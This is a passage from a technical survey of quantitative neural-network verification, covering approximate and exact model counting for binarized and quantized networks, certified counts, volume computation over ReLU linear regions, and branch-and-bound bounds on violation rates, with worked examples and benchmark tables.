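Exhaustive checking would also have worked for the robustness queries. Running the largest network on all 75 million versions of an image with five bits flipped takes roughly 4 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Checking every version becomes impractical only with more flips. With 15, there are about 2.5 × 10^17 versions.

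### What makes a formula slow

Of the 31 formulas that NPAQ failed to solve, 27 came from the largest network, which had three hidden layers. The violation rate had little effect on the running time, which depended more on two other factors.

The CNF encoding can be large. NPAQ took at most a minute to write each formula, but the formulas reached about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses for networks with at most a few hundred hidden units. Almost all of those variables are auxiliary variables from the sorting circuits, and the solver has to assign them values even though the count excludes them.

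The other is the length of the XOR constraints. As Meel and Akshay (2020) explain in *Sparse Hashing for Scalable Approximate Model Counting*, a standard constraint includes half of the variables on average, and SAT solvers slow down as constraints get longer. Projection shortens the constraints because they only need to cover the input bits. For a 100-pixel image, the average length is 50, instead of more than a million for the full formula. But even an XOR of 50 variables takes 2^49 clauses without auxiliary variables.

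Long XORs are especially troublesome when the solver has to prove that a cell contains no more solutions. Modern SAT solvers learn new clauses by resolution, a rule that combines two clauses to cancel a variable. *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting* (2015) points out that parity constraints are fundamentally difficult for resolution. Adding the equations instead can expose a contradiction quickly. For example, x1 XOR x2 = 1, x2 XOR x3 = 1 and x1 XOR x3 = 1 can't all hold, because adding them modulo 2 cancels every variable and leaves 0 = 1.

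### What later versions changed

ApproxMC now uses CryptoMiniSat, a SAT solver that stores XOR constraints directly and combines them by this kind of elimination. Zhang and colleagues also list a technique that recovers XORs encoded in a formula's ordinary clauses.

Another approach is to make the constraints shorter. If each bit has less than a 50% chance of inclusion, two inputs that differ in only a few bits will often get the same parity. With a 10% chance per bit, a constraint separates two inputs that differ in two bits only 18% of the time, so the constraints are no longer pairwise independent. Meel and Akshay showed that a weaker condition is enough: cell sizes must stay concentrated around their average. They built sparser constraints that meet this condition, and report faster counting with equally strong guarantees.

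The search for m has also improved. The 2013 version drew a new set of constraints for every m it tried. A larger m could produce a larger cell by chance, and the program tried the values one after another. The current version keeps one list of constraints and adds them in order, so the cell can only shrink. This allows a binary search, so the number of solver calls per round grows with the logarithm of the number of input bits. The solver can also keep learned clauses between calls. Any solution found with m + 1 constraints is still a solution with m, so the program stores it for reuse.

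The number of rounds needed at ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2 has also fallen, from 137 under the formula of Chakraborty and colleagues to nine today. A further version from 2023 makes each round less likely to fail by rounding the cell counts, which helps most when the user wants high confidence.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a recent version of ApproxMC on NPAQ's 960 robustness formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, and it solved 770. NPAQ had solved 934 in 2019, but on different hardware and with a time limit more than 17 times as long. The CNF encoding remained a bottleneck, because a version of ApproxMC that handles each unit's constraint directly, without turning it into clauses, solved 868 within the 5,000-second limit.

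## Exact and independently checked counts for low-precision networks

ApproxMC's counts are approximate, and a bug in the software could make them wrong. Decision diagrams give exact counts for small binarized networks, and another tool does the same for some networks with 8-bit numbers. For larger binarized networks the count stays approximate, but a separate program can check the steps that led to it.

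### Counting with a decision diagram

A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a flowchart for a true-or-false function. Each node tests one input bit and has one edge for 0 and one for 1. Every path tests the bits in the same order and ends at the function's value, 0 or 1. The diagram stores identical parts once and skips any test that makes no difference, so it can be far smaller than a table of all inputs.

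Take a majority unit, which outputs 1 when at least two of its three input bits are 1. Its diagram has four nodes:

| Node | Bit tested | Next if 0 | Next if 1 | Share of inputs ending at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1 | B | C | 1/2 |
| B | x2 | end at 0 | D | 1/4 |
| C | x2 | D | end at 1 | 3/4 |
| D | x3 | end at 0 | end at 1 | 1/2 |

Both B and C lead to D, because after one 0 and one 1, in either order, only the last bit matters. Filling in the last column from the bottom up gives the count in a single pass. The end points have shares of 0 and 1, and each node's share is the average of the shares at its two successors. Node A has a share of 1/2, so the unit outputs 1 on 4 of the 8 inputs.

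The pass takes time proportional to the number of nodes, not the number of inputs. If the bits are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1, the pass still works with a weighted average instead of a plain one. For example, if each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, the majority unit outputs 1 with probability 0.972.

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea for any cardinality constraint. To decide whether at least k of n literals are true, each node only has to record how many have been true and how many false so far. The path ends at 1 after the k-th true literal and at 0 after the (n − k + 1)-th false literal. This takes k(n − k + 1) nodes. For a unit that needs at least 51 of its 100 inputs to be 1, the diagram has 2,550 nodes, whereas the simplest clause encoding takes about 10^29 clauses.

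### Joining the layers

For each unit in a layer, BDD4BNN adds a variable that must be 1 exactly when the unit fires, and joins the units' diagrams with "and". The combined diagram relates the layer's input bits to its output bits. To connect two layers, the tool joins their diagrams in the same way and eliminates the bits passed between them. The count stays correct because each input determines those bits.

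For example, let h1 be 1 when at least two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, and let h2 be 1 only when all three are. A unit in the next layer fires when h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. Eliminating h1 and h2 leaves the condition that exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1, which holds for 3 of the 8 possible inputs.

In this example, h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 can never occur together, so the second layer's diagram can omit that case. BDD4BNN does this at every layer. It starts from a diagram of the input region, such as all images within a certain number of bit flips of a given image, and works out which bit patterns can reach each layer.

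The final output is one diagram per label. The number of violating inputs is the size of the region minus the count for the correct label, and the other diagrams show which wrong labels the network assigns. One network gave the label 2 to every misclassified image close to a certain handwritten 1. Building the diagrams takes most of the running time, and further questions about the same region can then be answered quickly. With model counting, the formula is quick to write but each count takes a long time.

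### Where diagrams grow too large

Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ on four networks for handwritten digits, with ten images each. The times below are averages over the images that NPAQ could finish:

| Input bits | Units in hidden layers | NPAQ, up to 2 flips | BDD4BNN, up to 2 flips | NPAQ, up to 4 flips | BDD4BNN, up to 4 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 271 s | 0.65 s | 3,862 s | 662 s |
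| 100 | 50, 20 | 188 s | 0.14 s | 1,862 s | 45 s |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 363 s | 2.0 s | 9,008 s | 1,505 s |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 3,831 s | 5.5 s | 7,979 s | 6.4 s |

BDD4BNN was faster every time, but on the networks with 100 first-layer units, its speed advantage shrank quickly as the region grew. With six flips, it failed on all ten images for both of these networks. The 784-bit network still took only 238 seconds.

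Wide layers are the main difficulty. A single unit needs one running tally, but a layer of 100 units needs 100, because each unit negates a different set of bits. Two partial inputs can share a node only if they agree on every tally that still matters, and they rarely do. A small input region helps by limiting the number of partial inputs. Without that limit, even tiny networks are hard. The computation over all 2^36 inputs of a network with 25 hidden units took three hours and 153 million nodes. For a network with 64 input bits and 10 hidden units, it did not finish in eight hours.

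Exhaustive checking is again competitive when the region is small. A 100-bit image has about 4.1 million versions with up to four flipped bits, and a graphics processor could run them all through the first network in the table in under a second, while BDD4BNN took 11 minutes. BDD4BNN has the advantage on the 784-bit network with six flips, where the region holds about 3 × 10^14 images.

The exact counts also served as a test of NPAQ. Of its 115 counts, 89 (77%) were within a factor of 1.8 of the exact count, slightly below the 80% it guarantees. A gap this small could be due to chance, and the comparison may also be unfair. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* that BDD4BNN counted images whose label differed from the correct one, while NPAQ counts images whose label differs from the one the network gave the original image.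 These sets differ whenever the network misclassifies the original, as it did in 14 of the 40 combinations of network and image.

The 2023 paper adopts NPAQ's definition and presents a successor, BNNQuanalyst, which spreads the work over several processor cores. Running the individual diagram operations in parallel helped on large problems, as did building the parts of a layer in parallel. Building all the layers at once did not help, because each layer must then cover bit patterns that the previous layer never produces. Zhang and colleagues report that BNNQuanalyst can be hundreds of times faster on average than approximate counting. The largest networks still have 784 input bits and 200 hidden units.

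### Exact counts for fixed-point networks

Many small devices run quantized networks, which store each number in a few bits, usually more than one. Downing, Eiers and colleagues count misclassified inputs for such networks with a tool called VerQ2 in *Quantitative Symbolic Robustness Verification for Quantized Neural Networks*. Their experiments use 8-bit fixed-point numbers with four bits after the point, so every value is a multiple of 1/16 between −8 and 7.9375. An input that ranges from −1 to 1 can take only 33 values, so the number of violating inputs is finite.

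VerQ2 explores the network path by path, like the tools from program analysis. Each hidden unit has three branches instead of two: its output can be 0, the largest representable number, or something in between. The tool also reproduces the network's rounding. The product of two multiples of 1/16 is a multiple of 1/256, which the network rounds to the nearest 1/16. In whole numbers, e/256 rounds to n/16 exactly when

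16n − 8 ≤ e < 16n + 8.

For instance, 5/16 times 7/16 is 35/256, which rounds to the nearest sixteenth, 2/16. The count therefore applies to the network as it runs on the device.

At the end of each path, VerQ2 has to count the violating inputs that satisfy the path's constraints. LattE, the polytope counter used for ordinary programs, failed to solve even simple cases within an hour. VerQ2 instead uses the solver Z3 to find one violating input, adds a constraint that excludes it, and repeats until none are left. The work grows with the number of violations, so the method suits networks that rarely violate the property.

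Downing and colleagues tried it on networks that detect Parkinson's disease from 22 measurements of a patient's voice. For one patient, they let two measurements vary freely, which gives 33² = 1,089 inputs. One network misclassified 12 of these inputs, and another misclassified 273. Over 11 such regions, however, the first network had the higher average violation rate, 9.6% against 4.6%. A single region can therefore be a poor basis for choosing between networks, even when the counts are exact.

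In a larger test, 11 of the 22 measurements could vary by up to 0.2. The 16 networks had between 15 and 70 hidden units, and each of the 160 queries had a limit of 30 minutes. VerQ2 gave an exact count for 119 queries, in about a minute on average. For 114 of these the count was zero, which a decision verifier could also have established. Only the other five counts were non-zero.

For the other 41 queries, VerQ2 reported only the number of violations it had found, which is a guaranteed lower bound. On average, this bound on the violation rate was 5.6 percentage points below the one that PROVERO's sampling tests supported. Sampling is the better choice when violations are common, but it can miss rare ones. For one query, VerQ2 counted exactly 374 violations among 2.95 billion inputs, and random sampling would need about 8 million runs on average to find one.

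Downing and colleagues estimate that running every input would have taken at least 22 hours per query, a figure that reflects a slow implementation. For networks this small, a graphics processor could check 3 billion inputs in seconds. VerQ2's advantage over exhaustive checking would become clear only if more of the network's inputs varied or each number used more bits.

### Native constraints and checkable counts

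A bug in the counting program can make an exact count wrong. SAT solvers address this by writing a proof that a simpler program can check. Yang and colleagues applied this practice to approximate counting for binarized networks. They had to change the solver first, because the proofs for the usual clause encoding were too large.

Their solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, treats each unit as a single constraint that the output is 1 exactly when at least k of the n literals are true. It tracks how many literals are true and how many are undecided. Once k are true, the output must be 1. Once too few are undecided to reach k, the output must be 0. The solver also infers literals from the output. If the output is 0 and k − 1 literals are already true, the rest must be false.

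A small example from the paper has a unit whose output x4 is 1 when at least two of x1, not x2 and x3 are true. The formula requires x4 to be 0, and it requires an odd number of x1, x2 and x3 to be true. It also contains the clauses (x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x3). The proof that no assignment satisfies all of this runs as follows:

1. Suppose x3 is true. Since x4 is 0, x1 and not x2 must both be false, so x2 is true. This contradicts (x1 or not x2), so x3 is false.
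2. The clause (not x1 or x3) now makes x1 false, and (x1 or not x2) makes x2 false.
3. None of the three variables is true, but the number of true ones has to be odd.

Whenever the solver draws a conclusion from a unit and needs that conclusion for the proof, it records it as a short clause with a reference to the unit. The checker recomputes the tally to confirm it. Yang and colleagues proved the checker correct, down to its machine code.

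A certificate for a count contains more than one such proof. It states how many random XOR constraints the counter added and lists the solutions that remained. The checker, CertCheck-BNN, tests whether the listed solutions are valid and has the solver prove that there are no others.

### What the certificate proves

A valid certificate proves that the counter carried out its algorithm correctly for the random choices it made, but not that the count is close to the truth. If the XOR constraints leave unusually few solutions, the checker will accept the resulting low count. At the default settings, up to one run in five may be off by more than a factor of 1.8. This limit assumes that nobody selects the random bits to get a particular result. A developer who could try many sets of random bits might keep the one with the lowest count, and its certificate would still be valid.

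When a formula has fewer solutions than ApproxMC's threshold, the counter lists them all without using randomness, and the certificate proves the exact count. At least 125 of the 960 formulas in the benchmark fall below the threshold because they have no solutions.

The certificate also applies only to the formula, so the checker can't detect mistakes in translating the trained network or the property into that formula. Native constraints make such mistakes easier to spot, since each unit is one line of the input file instead of thousands of clauses.

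The benchmark consists of NPAQ's robustness formulas. With 5,000 seconds per tool, the results were:

| Encoding | Counted, with certificate | Certificate also checked | Share fully certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses (CNF) | 663 | 41 | 4% |
| Native constraints | 832 | 827 | 86% |

Most of the gap comes from checking. A certificate has to give the value of every variable in each listed solution, and the clause encoding can add millions of helper variables. On formulas that both versions fully certified, the native version was 218 times faster on average. That average covers at most 41 formulas, so the 86% is a better measure of what the method can do. Ganak, an exact model counter for CNF formulas, solved 424 of the 960 without producing any certificates.

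During development, Yang and colleagues ran the benchmark through the proof checker and found a bug in the solver, which they then fixed. When a unit's output is 0, the solver rewrites the unit's constraint. For example, "fewer than two of these three literals are true" becomes "at least two of their negations are true". The solver negated the literals in the constraint but not in the index that determines when it updates the tallies, so it sometimes drew false conclusions about the unit. They describe the bug as hard to find by ordinary testing.

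### From the low-precision network to the original

All of these counts are about the low-precision network. If engineers trained it from a full-precision original, the original may fail on different inputs, even when the two networks have the same violation rate. For example, suppose a full-precision unit fires when

2·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 ≥ 1.5,

where each input is 0 or 1. This happens exactly when x1 is 1. Replacing the weights with +1 and the threshold with 2 gives the majority unit. Both units fire on 4 of the 8 inputs, but they disagree on two. Only the original fires on (1, 0, 0), and only the majority unit fires on (0, 1, 1).

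The low-precision version can therefore have more violations than the original or fewer. If the property is that the unit must not fire when x1 is 0, the original has no violations, while the majority unit violates the property on one of the four inputs in the region. If the property is that the unit must not fire when exactly one input is 1, the original violates it on one of three inputs and the majority unit on none. In this second case, an exact or certified count of zero would be correct for the low-precision version, even though the original has a violation.

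The count is valid when the network in use is the low-precision one, as in many embedded devices. For a network that runs in full precision, a tool has to compute or bound the violation rate from the original weights.

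## Adding up the volumes of linear regions

A ReLU network is linear on each of its activation regions, so the violating inputs in each region form a polytope. The exact violation rate is the total volume of these polytopes divided by the volume of the input region. This method works on the original full-precision weights, but it is practical only for networks with few inputs and a manageable number of regions.

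### The procedure on the running example

When the input region is a box and all inputs are equally likely, the procedure is:

1. List the activation regions inside the box.
2. For each one, write down the linear formula for the output and the region's inequalities. Every active unit has a weighted sum above 0, and every inactive unit has one of at most 0.
3. Add the inequality for a violating output. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a polytope, which may be empty.
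4. Compute the volume of each polytope, add the volumes, and divide by the volume of the box.

The running example is N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the unit square, with a violation wherever N is above 0. The first unit switches on at the diagonal from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the second at the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The diagonals cut the square into four triangles, each of area 1/4:

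| Active units | Corners of the region | N in the region | Violating part | Violating area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0), (1, 1) | 2·x2 − 1 | where x2 > 1/2 | 1/8 |
| first | (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1), (0, 1) | x1 + x2 − 1 | all of it | 1/4 |
| second | (1/2, 1/2), (0, 0), (1, 0) | x2 − x1 | none | 0 |
| neither | (1/2, 1/2), (0, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | none | 0 |

With both units active, the violating part is the triangle with corners (1/2, 1/2), (1, 1/2) and (1, 1), which has two perpendicular sides of length 1/2 and so an area of 1/8. With only the first unit active, N is positive throughout the region, which adds its full area of 1/4. The total is 3/8. As a check, the two violating triangles together form a trapezoid with parallel sides of 1 and 1/2 and a height of 1/2. Its area is also 3/8.

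The areas of the four regions add up to 1, the area of the square. Checking this sum is a useful test of an implementation, because a missed region makes the total too small.

If the input region is a general polytope instead of a box, its inequalities join the others. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (2023) handles such regions this way.

### Shared borders

As Stargalla and colleagues note, the inequalities for active and inactive units place every input in exactly one region. Volume programs usually treat "above" as "at least", so the polytopes they measure share their borders. This doesn't affect the total, because each border lies in a hyperplane and has zero volume. In the running example, the shared borders are line segments, which have no area.

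Some activation regions are flat. Stargalla and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs and six hidden units that has seven activation regions, two of which are only half-lines. A program that adds up volumes can skip flat regions because they have zero volume. Borders and flat regions matter only if the inputs lie on a grid or if the input distribution gives them positive probability, as it would with a sensor that often reads exactly 0.

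### The volume of one polytope

The most direct method is triangulation, which cuts the polytope into simplices. A simplex is the simplest solid shape in its dimension, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. In n dimensions it has corners v0, v1, …, vn and volume

|det(v1 − v0, …, vn − v0)| / n!.

For the violating triangle with both units active, the two difference vectors from (1/2, 1/2) are (1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). Their determinant is 1/4, and dividing by 2! gives an area of 1/8.

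The number of simplices grows quickly with the dimension. The standard triangulation of an n-dimensional cube uses n! simplices, which is 120 in five dimensions, 3.6 million in ten and 1.3 trillion in fifteen. Triangulation also needs the polytope's corners, but a network's regions are given as inequalities. The cube is defined by 2n inequalities but has 2^n corners.

Jim Lawrence's formula from 1991 avoids the simplices and sums over the corners instead. It applies when exactly n of the polytope's inequalities a_i·x ≤ b_i hold with equality at each corner. Choose a linear function f(x) = c·x + d that is not constant along any edge. At each corner v, write c as a combination γ1·a1 + … + γn·an of the inequalities that hold with equality there. The volume is then

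Σ f(v)^n / (n! · |det(a1, …, an)| · γ1 · … · γn).

The same violating triangle has the inequalities x1 ≤ 1, −x2 ≤ −1/2 and −x1 + x2 ≤ 0. With f = x1 + x2 − 1, the determinant is 1 at the two corners where f is not zero, and the terms are:

| Corner | f | γ1, γ2 | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | not needed | 0 |
| (1, 1/2) | 1/2 | 1, −1 | −1/8 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2, 1 | 1/4 |

The sum is again 1/8. In larger problems, the positive and negative terms can be far bigger than the volume, so rounding errors can ruin the result. Computing with exact fractions avoids these errors but takes longer.

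A third method, Barvinok's algorithm, counts the whole-number points in a polytope without listing them. It represents each point as a power of a variable. For the numbers 0 to 3, this gives

1 + z + z² + z³ = 1/(1 − z) − z⁴/(1 − z).

The first fraction represents all whole numbers from 0 upwards, and the second removes those from 4 upwards. As z approaches 1, the difference approaches 4, which is the count. In higher dimensions, each corner of the polytope contributes such fractions, so a short formula can represent trillions of points. The first implementation was LattE, the tool that program analysts used to count paths.

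Such counts also give volumes. Enlarging the same triangle by a factor of 2k moves its corners to (k, k), (2k, k) and (2k, 2k), so it contains (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 points with whole-number coordinates. For large k this is about k²/2. Dividing by 4k², the factor by which the area grew, gives 1/8, the area of the original triangle.

Even for inputs that lie on a grid, computing a volume may be more practical than counting them. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that volumes are much faster to compute and often close to the count. They also describe a bound on the difference that takes almost no extra time to compute.

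Computing an exact volume is #P-hard in general, and all these methods stop working at a fairly low dimension. Zhang and colleagues describe Vinci, a tool with five volume algorithms. Only one of the five works from inequalities alone. It is very efficient in about 10 dimensions but can run out of memory just above that. *Practical volume estimation by a new annealing schedule for cooling convex bodies* (Chalkis, Emiris and Fisikopoulos, 2019) puts the general limit for exact programs at about 15 dimensions.

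### Estimating a volume with a random walk

In higher dimensions, an estimate is often the only option. Drawing points from a box around the polytope fails because the polytope may fill almost none of the box. In 20 dimensions, even a ball fills only about 2.5 × 10^−8 of the smallest cube that contains it. Random-walk methods break such a tiny fraction into a product of larger ones:

1. Intersect the polytope P with smaller and smaller balls to get nested bodies P0 = P, P1, …, Pm.
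2. Use a random walk to draw nearly uniform points from each body, and record the share r_i of the points from P_i that also lie in P_(i+1).
3. Compute the volume of the smallest ball from its formula, and estimate the share s of it that lies inside P.
4. Return (volume of the ball) · s / (r0 · r1 · … · r_(m−1)).

Suppose the smallest body fills 2^−30 of the polytope. Estimating this share directly with a relative standard error of 5.5% would take about 360 billion independent points. Estimating it as a product of 30 ratios of 1/2, with 10,000 independent points for each, gives about the same error with 300,000 points in total.

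The usual random walk is hit-and-run. From the current point, it picks a random direction, finds where the line in that direction leaves the polytope, and jumps to a random point on the segment inside. For example, from the point (0.8, 0.6) in the violating triangle with both units active, a horizontal direction gives the segment from x1 = 0.6 to x1 = 1, and the next x1 is drawn uniformly from that range. Each step takes less computation if the walk moves only along the coordinate axes.

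Successive points are close together at first, so the walk needs many steps before a point is nearly independent of where it started. When the walk moves in random directions in n dimensions, the known bound on the number of steps grows like n²·(R/r)², where r is the radius of a ball inside the polytope and R is the radius of a ball around it. A long, thin polytope therefore needs many more steps unless the program first stretches it into a rounder shape.

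In practice, tools take far fewer steps than the theory requires, so their error settings are not guarantees. Chalkis and colleagues found that an ordinary confidence interval often made their program stop too early, because the points were not truly uniform. Their program instead stops once its recent estimates have stabilized, a practical rule that doesn't provide probabilistic bounds.

Chalkis and Fisikopoulos (2020), in *volesti*, present a package that includes this method and scales to hundreds of dimensions. In one test, they integrated a quadratic function over random polytopes and compared the package with an exact method:

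| Dimensions | Exact method | volesti | Error of volesti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 s | 4 s | 10.7% |
| 10 | 3.6 s | 12 s | 0.6% |
| 15 | 471 s | 33 s | 8.0% |
| 20 | did not finish | 64 s | unknown |

For an 80-dimensional cube described by inequalities, volesti took 0.66 seconds and was off by 6.8%. For an 80-dimensional polytope described by its corners, it took 83 seconds and was off by 7.4%. A network's linear regions are also described by inequalities, which was the faster case, but they may be less regular than a cube.

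A random walk is most useful when a violating polytope is extremely small. If the polytope fills 10^−12 of the box, sampling the whole box would take about a trillion runs of the network to hit it once, but a walk that starts inside the polytope can still measure its volume. Since volumes are never negative, a relative error of at most 10% in every polytope means a relative error of at most 10% in the total. However, to keep the overall error probability below δ, the user has to divide δ among all the polytopes.

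### Properties that contain an "or"

Polytopes from different activation regions don't overlap, but a property can produce overlapping polytopes within a single region. Suppose the running example has a second output, M = x1, and an input violates the property if N > 0 or M > 3/4. In the region where both units are active, the first condition covers an area of 1/8 and the second covers 3/16. Adding them gives 10/32, but this counts the overlap of 3/32 twice, so the correct area is 7/32.

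Subtracting the overlap is the simplest case of inclusion–exclusion. With k conditions, the full formula adds and subtracts the volumes of up to 2^k − 1 intersections. This is often unnecessary. If each condition is a single inequality, a program can measure the region where the first holds, then the region where the second holds but the first does not, and so on, using only k polytopes. In the example, the two polytopes have areas of 4/32 and 3/32.

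For a classifier, counting the safe inputs is even easier. An image with ten possible labels is classified correctly if the correct label outscores the other nine. Within a linear region, these nine conditions are linear inequalities, so the safe inputs form a single polytope. Subtracting its volume from the region's gives the violating volume. Inclusion–exclusion over the nine ways to misclassify the image would need up to 511 volumes per region.

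If every condition is itself an "and" of many inequalities, cutting the union into separate pieces can take a very large number of polytopes. Richard Karp and Michael Luby's sampling method from the 1980s then avoids the cutting:

1. Compute or estimate the volume of each polytope, and let V be the sum.
2. Choose a polytope with probability proportional to its volume, and draw a uniform point from it.
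3. Count how many of the polytopes contain the point. If there are c, record 1/c.
4. Repeat, and multiply the average of the recorded values by V.

In the example, V is 10/32. A point lands in the overlap with probability 6/10 and scores 1/2 there. Otherwise it scores 1. The average score is 0.7, and multiplying it by V gives the correct area, 7/32. With k polytopes, the score is never below 1/k, so the number of samples needed for a given relative error depends on k and not on how small the union is. For 20 polytopes, about 2,000 points are enough for a standard error of 10%.

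Merging polytopes can also save work. Zhang and colleagues describe a strategy that drops an inequality when the formula holds on both sides of it. For instance, if outputs of exactly 0 also count as violations, the running example violates its property throughout the two regions where the second unit is inactive. The program can then ignore the first unit and measure the single triangle x1 ≤ x2, which has area 1/2. Adding 1/8 from the region where both units are active gives a total of 5/8.

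### Inputs that are not equally likely

If some inputs are more likely than others, the program integrates the probability density over each violating polytope instead of computing its volume. In the running example, suppose x1 is uniform and x2 has density 2·x2. The region where only the first unit is active then contributes

∫ 2·x2 · (2·x2 − 1) dx2 = 5/12,

where x2 runs from 1/2 to 1 and 2·x2 − 1 is the width of the region at that height. The region with both units active contributes 1/6 in the same way, so the violation rate is 7/12.

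Weighted model integration generalizes this to any mixture of true-or-false variables and linear inequalities. For each consistent way of making the inequalities and the true-or-false variables true or false, the program integrates a weight function over the resulting polytope, and then adds the integrals. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, give a small example with numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false variable A. If A is true, x + y must be at most 1. There are three cases:

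| A | Inequality | Weight | Integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | x + y ≤ 1 | x | 1/6 |
| false | x + y ≤ 1 | x·y | 1/24 |
| false | x + y > 1 | y | 1/3 |

The integrals add up to 13/24. Dividing by this total turns the weights into probabilities, so the weights need not add up to 1. The probability that A is true is (1/6)/(13/24), or 4/13.

A ReLU unit works like an if-statement, so it fits this format. Each case then includes an activation pattern, and the method becomes the same sum over regions as before. But the format can also describe decision trees and random forests, so Morettin and colleagues can compute how often a network and a forest disagree. The input distribution can itself be a model learned from data. Exact integration works best with piecewise polynomial densities. A Gaussian needs either a piecewise polynomial approximation or random sampling.

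The first experiment used synthetic data on working hours, experience and hourly wages. A network with two hidden layers of eight units learned to predict whether a person earns more than $35,000 a year, with about 90% accuracy. The exact probabilities revealed faults that the accuracy did not. In one version, raising one of the three inputs should always have raised the score, but in about 20% of cases it did not. In another version, the training data included a wage penalty for women, and the network approved women much less often as its accuracy improved, even though sex was not an input.

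The second experiment measured speed on a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. For each of 100 test points, the program checked whether the predicted label changes with probability above 10% within a distance ε of the point. It first identified units that stay on or stay off throughout this region, so it did not have to branch on them. This cut the average time from 7.9 to 0.35 seconds at ε = 0.01, and from 276 to 71 seconds at ε = 0.1.

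At ε = 0.2, the 12 points that failed the check took 84 minutes each on average. Dividing each problem into up to 16 parts and stopping once the total passed 10% reduced this to 46 minutes. Random sampling could settle most of these cases in well under a second because a 10% threshold is easy to test, but it wouldn't give a proof.

Morettin and colleagues compared their program only with simpler versions of itself, and they kept the number of inputs at three so that each integral would be fast to compute. They left integration in high dimensions, such as over the pixels of an image, to future work.

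### How the number of regions grows

The number of regions is the other limit on exact enumeration. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts two ways of counting them. A layer of N units has 2^N on-off patterns, but N hyperplanes cut an n-dimensional space into only about N^n/n! regions when N is much larger than n. The precise maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(N, 0) to C(N, n). For a single layer of 50 units, this gives:

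| Inputs | Most regions possible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | 13.4 billion |
| 20 | 114 trillion |

A program should therefore search for the patterns that occur instead of trying every possible one. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a layer-by-layer search. The first layer's hyperplanes cut the input space into cells. Within each cell, the second layer's weighted sums are linear in the inputs, so they cut the cell with further hyperplanes, and the same step repeats for each later layer. Other algorithms start in one region and step across its borders into neighbouring regions. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that programs can process some of these splits in parallel, and *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses parallel enumeration to certify the stability of control systems.

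Morettin and colleagues' network has only 96 hidden units, but it can have up to 5,489 regions after its first layer and up to 165 billion after all three. Real networks usually have far fewer regions than these limits allow. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick showed in 2019 that the average number of regions in a randomly initialized network grows roughly like N^n/n!, where N is now the total number of hidden units across all layers. In their experiments, training had little effect on this growth. For the 96-unit network, the formula gives about 147,000 regions.

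For an ACAS Xu network, with 300 hidden units and five inputs, the same formula gives about 20 billion regions. Measuring them all would take one processor core about eight months, even at a millisecond each. A property that covers only a small part of the input space involves fewer regions, and training can also help. *DISCO Verification* (Girard-Satabin, Varasse et al., 2021) tests a training technique that aims to reduce the number of linear regions. But with ten inputs instead of five, the formula gives more than 10^18 regions for 300 units, far too many to list. Tools such as *BaB-prob* therefore split on a ReLU unit only where bounds on the output don't settle whether the property holds.

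## Certain bounds by splitting the problem

A box of inputs can contain thousands of linear regions and still be entirely safe or entirely violating. If a tool can prove either one for the whole box, it doesn't have to list the regions. Branch-and-bound methods split the problem into pieces, settle the pieces they can and split the rest again. As long as each proof is sound, the resulting bounds on the violation rate are certain.

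### Halving until every box is settled

In their paper on the #DNN-Verification problem, Marzari and colleagues describe an exact counter that needs only a decision verifier. For each box of inputs, it works as follows:

1. Ask the verifier whether any input in the box violates the property. If none does, the box adds nothing to the count.
2. Ask whether any input in the box satisfies the property. If none does, every input in the box is a violation, and the whole box counts.
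3. If the box contains both kinds of input, halve it and repeat the procedure on each half.

The query in step 2 is the same verification problem with the postcondition negated, so any sound and complete verifier can answer it. But each query can be slow, and the number of boxes grows quickly. In Marzari and colleagues' experiments, the counter took over three hours on networks with two inputs and reached the 24-hour limit on networks with five inputs, so they also developed a randomized method, CountingProVe.

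On a continuous region, the halving may never end. In the running example, part of the border between safe and violating inputs is a diagonal line, and some boxes still straddle it no matter how small they are. The procedure finishes only if the inputs lie on a grid, where a box eventually contains a single point. The count is then exact for that grid.

ProVe_SLR, a 2023 tool by Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, speeds up this kind of counting by computing quick bounds on the network's output for many boxes in parallel. It produced the exact violation rates listed earlier for three ACAS Xu networks, but each took 4.5 to 12.5 hours. A user who only needs to know that a rate is below 3% has to wait just as long.

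### Bounds that are valid at any time

PV, the tool of Boetius and colleagues, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate while it works, so the user can stop as soon as they are close enough. The running example, N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 − x2) on the unit square with violations where N is above 0, shows how such bounds behave. Suppose a perfect test could sort every square into "all violating", "all safe" or "mixed", ignoring edges, which have no area. Cutting each mixed square into four then gives:

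| Round | Violating area found | Safe area found | Mixed squares left | Bounds on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 0.5625 | 2 | 0.3125 to 0.4375 |
| 3 | 0.34375 | 0.59375 | 4 | 0.34375 to 0.40625 |

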